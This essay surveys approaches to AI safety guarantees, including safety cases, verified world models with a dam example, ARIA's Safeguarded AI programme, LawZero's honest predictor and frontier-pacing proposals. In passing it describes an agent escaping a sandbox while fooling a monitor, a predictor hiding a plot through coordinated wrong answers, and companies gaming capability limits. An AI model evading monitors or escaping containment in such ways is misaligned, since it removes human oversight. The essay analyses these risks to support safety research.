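A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose an AI agent can do serious damage only if it escapes from its sandbox (an isolated part of a computer) and a monitor fails to notice. Tests suggest that each failure happens at most once in 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, both happen together at most once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at fooling the monitor, so the combined rate could be close to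 one in 100. A safety case can include proofs, but it is not itself a proof, because someone has to judge how independent the failures are.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes guarantees with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
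- A **verifier** provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system runs a dam and decides each day how much water to release. In the world model, rain and rivers raise the water by 0 to 3 metres a day, and the gates can lower it by up to 4 metres a day. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 metres, the top of the dam. Engineers add one rule that overrides the AI: if the water is above 97 metres, the gates must lower it by at least 3 metres that day.

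The proof covers two cases. If the water is at 97 metres or less, it can't pass 100 metres by the next day, even if the AI releases nothing. If it is between 97 and 100 metres, the gates lower it by at least as much as the inflow can raise it. Water that starts at or below 100 metres therefore stays there for ever.

This works whatever AI makes the other decisions, including one that nobody understands. It also works without a weather forecast, because the proof covers every inflow from 0 to 3 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The world model can contain a range of things someone might do, instead of a prediction of what they will do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe across the whole range.

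The specification is harder to get right. The proof would still be correct even though releasing 4 metres of water in a day might flood a village downstream. Engineers routinely write specifications for limited properties, such as a robot not hitting anything. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that defining "harmful" advice from a chatbot is much harder, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world.

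They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, which removes some of the pressure that distorts proxies. Water at 90 metres meets the dam's specification as fully as water at 50 metres, so the system gains nothing by lowering the level further.

### When the world model is wrong

If a storm raises the water by 5 metres, the level can reach 101 metres even with the gates fully open. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that such storms don't happen.

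Großmann considers a sufficiently accurate world model a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. One of Großmann's examples is an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. This may be harmless at the time, but a new pathogen that relies on a similar interaction could emerge later. The same help would then also be useful for making a weapon, and no world model built before the pathogen emerged could have included that use.

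Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each of n days, the system meets its specification throughout with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an ε of one in 100,000, the dam has at least a 96% chance of staying safe for ten years and at least a 69% chance of staying safe for a century. But someone has to supply ε, which is harder for pathogens that don't exist yet than for rivers, because there are no past records to draw on.

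They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because the AI's model would have to be accurate only about the things its plan depends on, while a safety guarantee needs a model that covers every way harm could happen. Their best point is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. People can then argue about the assumption of 3 metres a day, which they can't do if it is hidden in a set of tests.

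A model that predicts well can still be unsafe to rely on. Yu (2026) explains in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors can also enter through observations, memory or planning, and can persist when the model updates. Language models can now write world models as code, but it is hard to know whether these world models are correct. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) notes that existing tests often assume a correct model is available for comparison, but in some situations it is unclear what the correct model would be.

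### Programmes in Britain and Canada

The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple designed around these ideas. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing power grids, under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

The plan has since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so the programme had less reason to develop specialised ones. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly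 available. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which the seL4 kernel and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the theory projects as closed and advertised rolling funding for cybersecurity work.

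ARIA's reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, not a failed proof. Still, the programme has moved from physical systems towards software. Engineers have the complete code of the software they are verifying, but to verify a physical system they need a model of much more of the world.

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a probability bound. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, describes an AI that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions if they seem too likely to do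 harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in many answers in a coordinated way. Suppose a plot stays hidden only if the predictor gets 50 particular answers wrong. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of all 50 errors would be one in $10^{50}$. But if a single flaw would cause all 50, they would be at least as likely as the flaw. The proof therefore depends on assumptions about how training works, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test them.

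The bound does not cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or larger systems that use the predictor to act. It is also defined relative to what the training data make it reasonable to expect, which may differ from what happens. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-labelling step must achieve but give no finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee".

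### When AI writes the proofs

AI has made proofs much cheaper. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, followed the next day. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, included Lean proofs for all ten results. Finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at customer prices.

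This could make a large difference to verifying particular systems. Few developers can put in as much work as the seL4 proof took. If proofs become much easier to produce, a verifier that certifies only systems with a proof will reject far fewer good systems. ARIA also expects proofs to be harder to cheat on than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The essay *Keep the Future Human* suggests that AI could extend proofs of simple properties from short programs to much more complex ones. One such property is that a person can shut the program down.

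Making proofs easier to produce does not make an undecidable question decidable. If an AI could find a proof for every program that runs for ever, anyone could solve the halting problem by running a program and the AI at the same time and waiting until either the program stopped or the AI proved that it never would.

A prover also does not supply the specification. The local smoothing conjecture had already been stated precisely when the models began work on it, but nobody has stated as precisely what it means to give honest advice.

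Even in mathematics, people have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a commentary on the August results, warns that an error in this translation goes undetected and leaves a true theorem about the wrong thing. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, found the main idea of one of these proofs deep in the paper and got no understanding from the Lean version. An engineer certifying a dam can use a proof that nobody understands if the checker accepts it, but someone has to understand the specification. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully".

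### What to do without a guarantee

Yampolskiy and Remmelt conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. That conclusion needs the premise that a failure could be permanent and affect everyone, because the lack of a guarantee isn't enough by itself. People fly in aircraft without one. With that premise, the case for a halt hardly depends on whether alignment is impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, wants a halt until somebody solves alignment, which makes sense only if a solution is at least conceivable. A halt would require countries to monitor one another's data centres, and it would delay the benefits of better AI.

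Großmann worries that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures people need now. Großmann would rather make institutions more resilient, monitor the effects of AI continuously instead of relying on a single certificate, and hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does. If AI agents flood a public consultation with comments, for example, developers and the institution should fix the problem together.

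Some governments are already spending money on resilience. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million for its AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats. Resilience is most useful against harms people can recover from. It does little about the permanent disaster Yampolskiy and Remmelt have in mind, unless it prevents that disaster.

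Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the more basic problem is predicting what an AI more intelligent than its makers will do. If that problem can't be solved, they think people will have to rethink AI safety and its relation to politics. But a rule like the one for the dam can limit the effects of an AI's decisions without anyone having to predict those decisions.

Other researchers expect technical work to succeed. Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "a family of engineering strategies for solving this problem in general" and explicitly include AI systems more intelligent than people. On its website, LawZero claims that its predictor works without hidden goals, "eliminating the risks caused by misalignment", a stronger claim than its paper supports. Bengio has become more optimistic about a technical solution, but told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could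 be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

The leading companies are continuing to develop AI while trying to manage the risk. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

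OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want all the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, which would in effect require a new safety case every time. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

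Such limits need a measure of ability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about 8, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects such limits to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models on rewards. Because perplexity would be a proxy for danger, companies could stay within the limit while their models became more dangerous in other ways.

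### A prize for proving alignment impossible

The essay *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposes a prize of about $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. During the Manhattan Project, physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. If they had found that it could, the essay argues, governments would have had good reason to lock up the world's uranium. A clear proof that alignment is impossible could similarly strengthen the case for regulating AI, and the prize money would not be spent if no proof exists.

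The physicists had a precise question about a gas whose properties they could measure. The prize doesn't yet have a precise question, and the essay accepts that someone would first have to define alignment and artificial general intelligence. Defining them may be harder than producing the proof. AI can now solve some open problems in mathematics for about $200 each, so $10 million might be better spent on finding the right statement to prove than on proving it.

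What an impossibility proof would change depends on exactly what it states. Rice's theorem, for example, has not stopped engineers from certifying particular programs. To stop a developer, a theorem would have to show that nobody can prove any sufficiently capable system aligned. It would also have to be limited to useful systems, because a system that refuses every request provably never gives harmful advice. The developer would then look for an assumption in the theorem that its own system does not meet.

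If the theorem ruled out only certainty, a developer could still claim to be 99.9% sure. Whether that is enough depends on what could go wrong and who would bear the risk, and mathematics can't settle that.

The essay may be right that even a failed attempt would teach researchers something about how to align AI. The prize would be more useful if it also paid for a disproof, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for P versus NP does. Disproving a well-chosen statement could mean describing a capable, useful system and proving that it is aligned.
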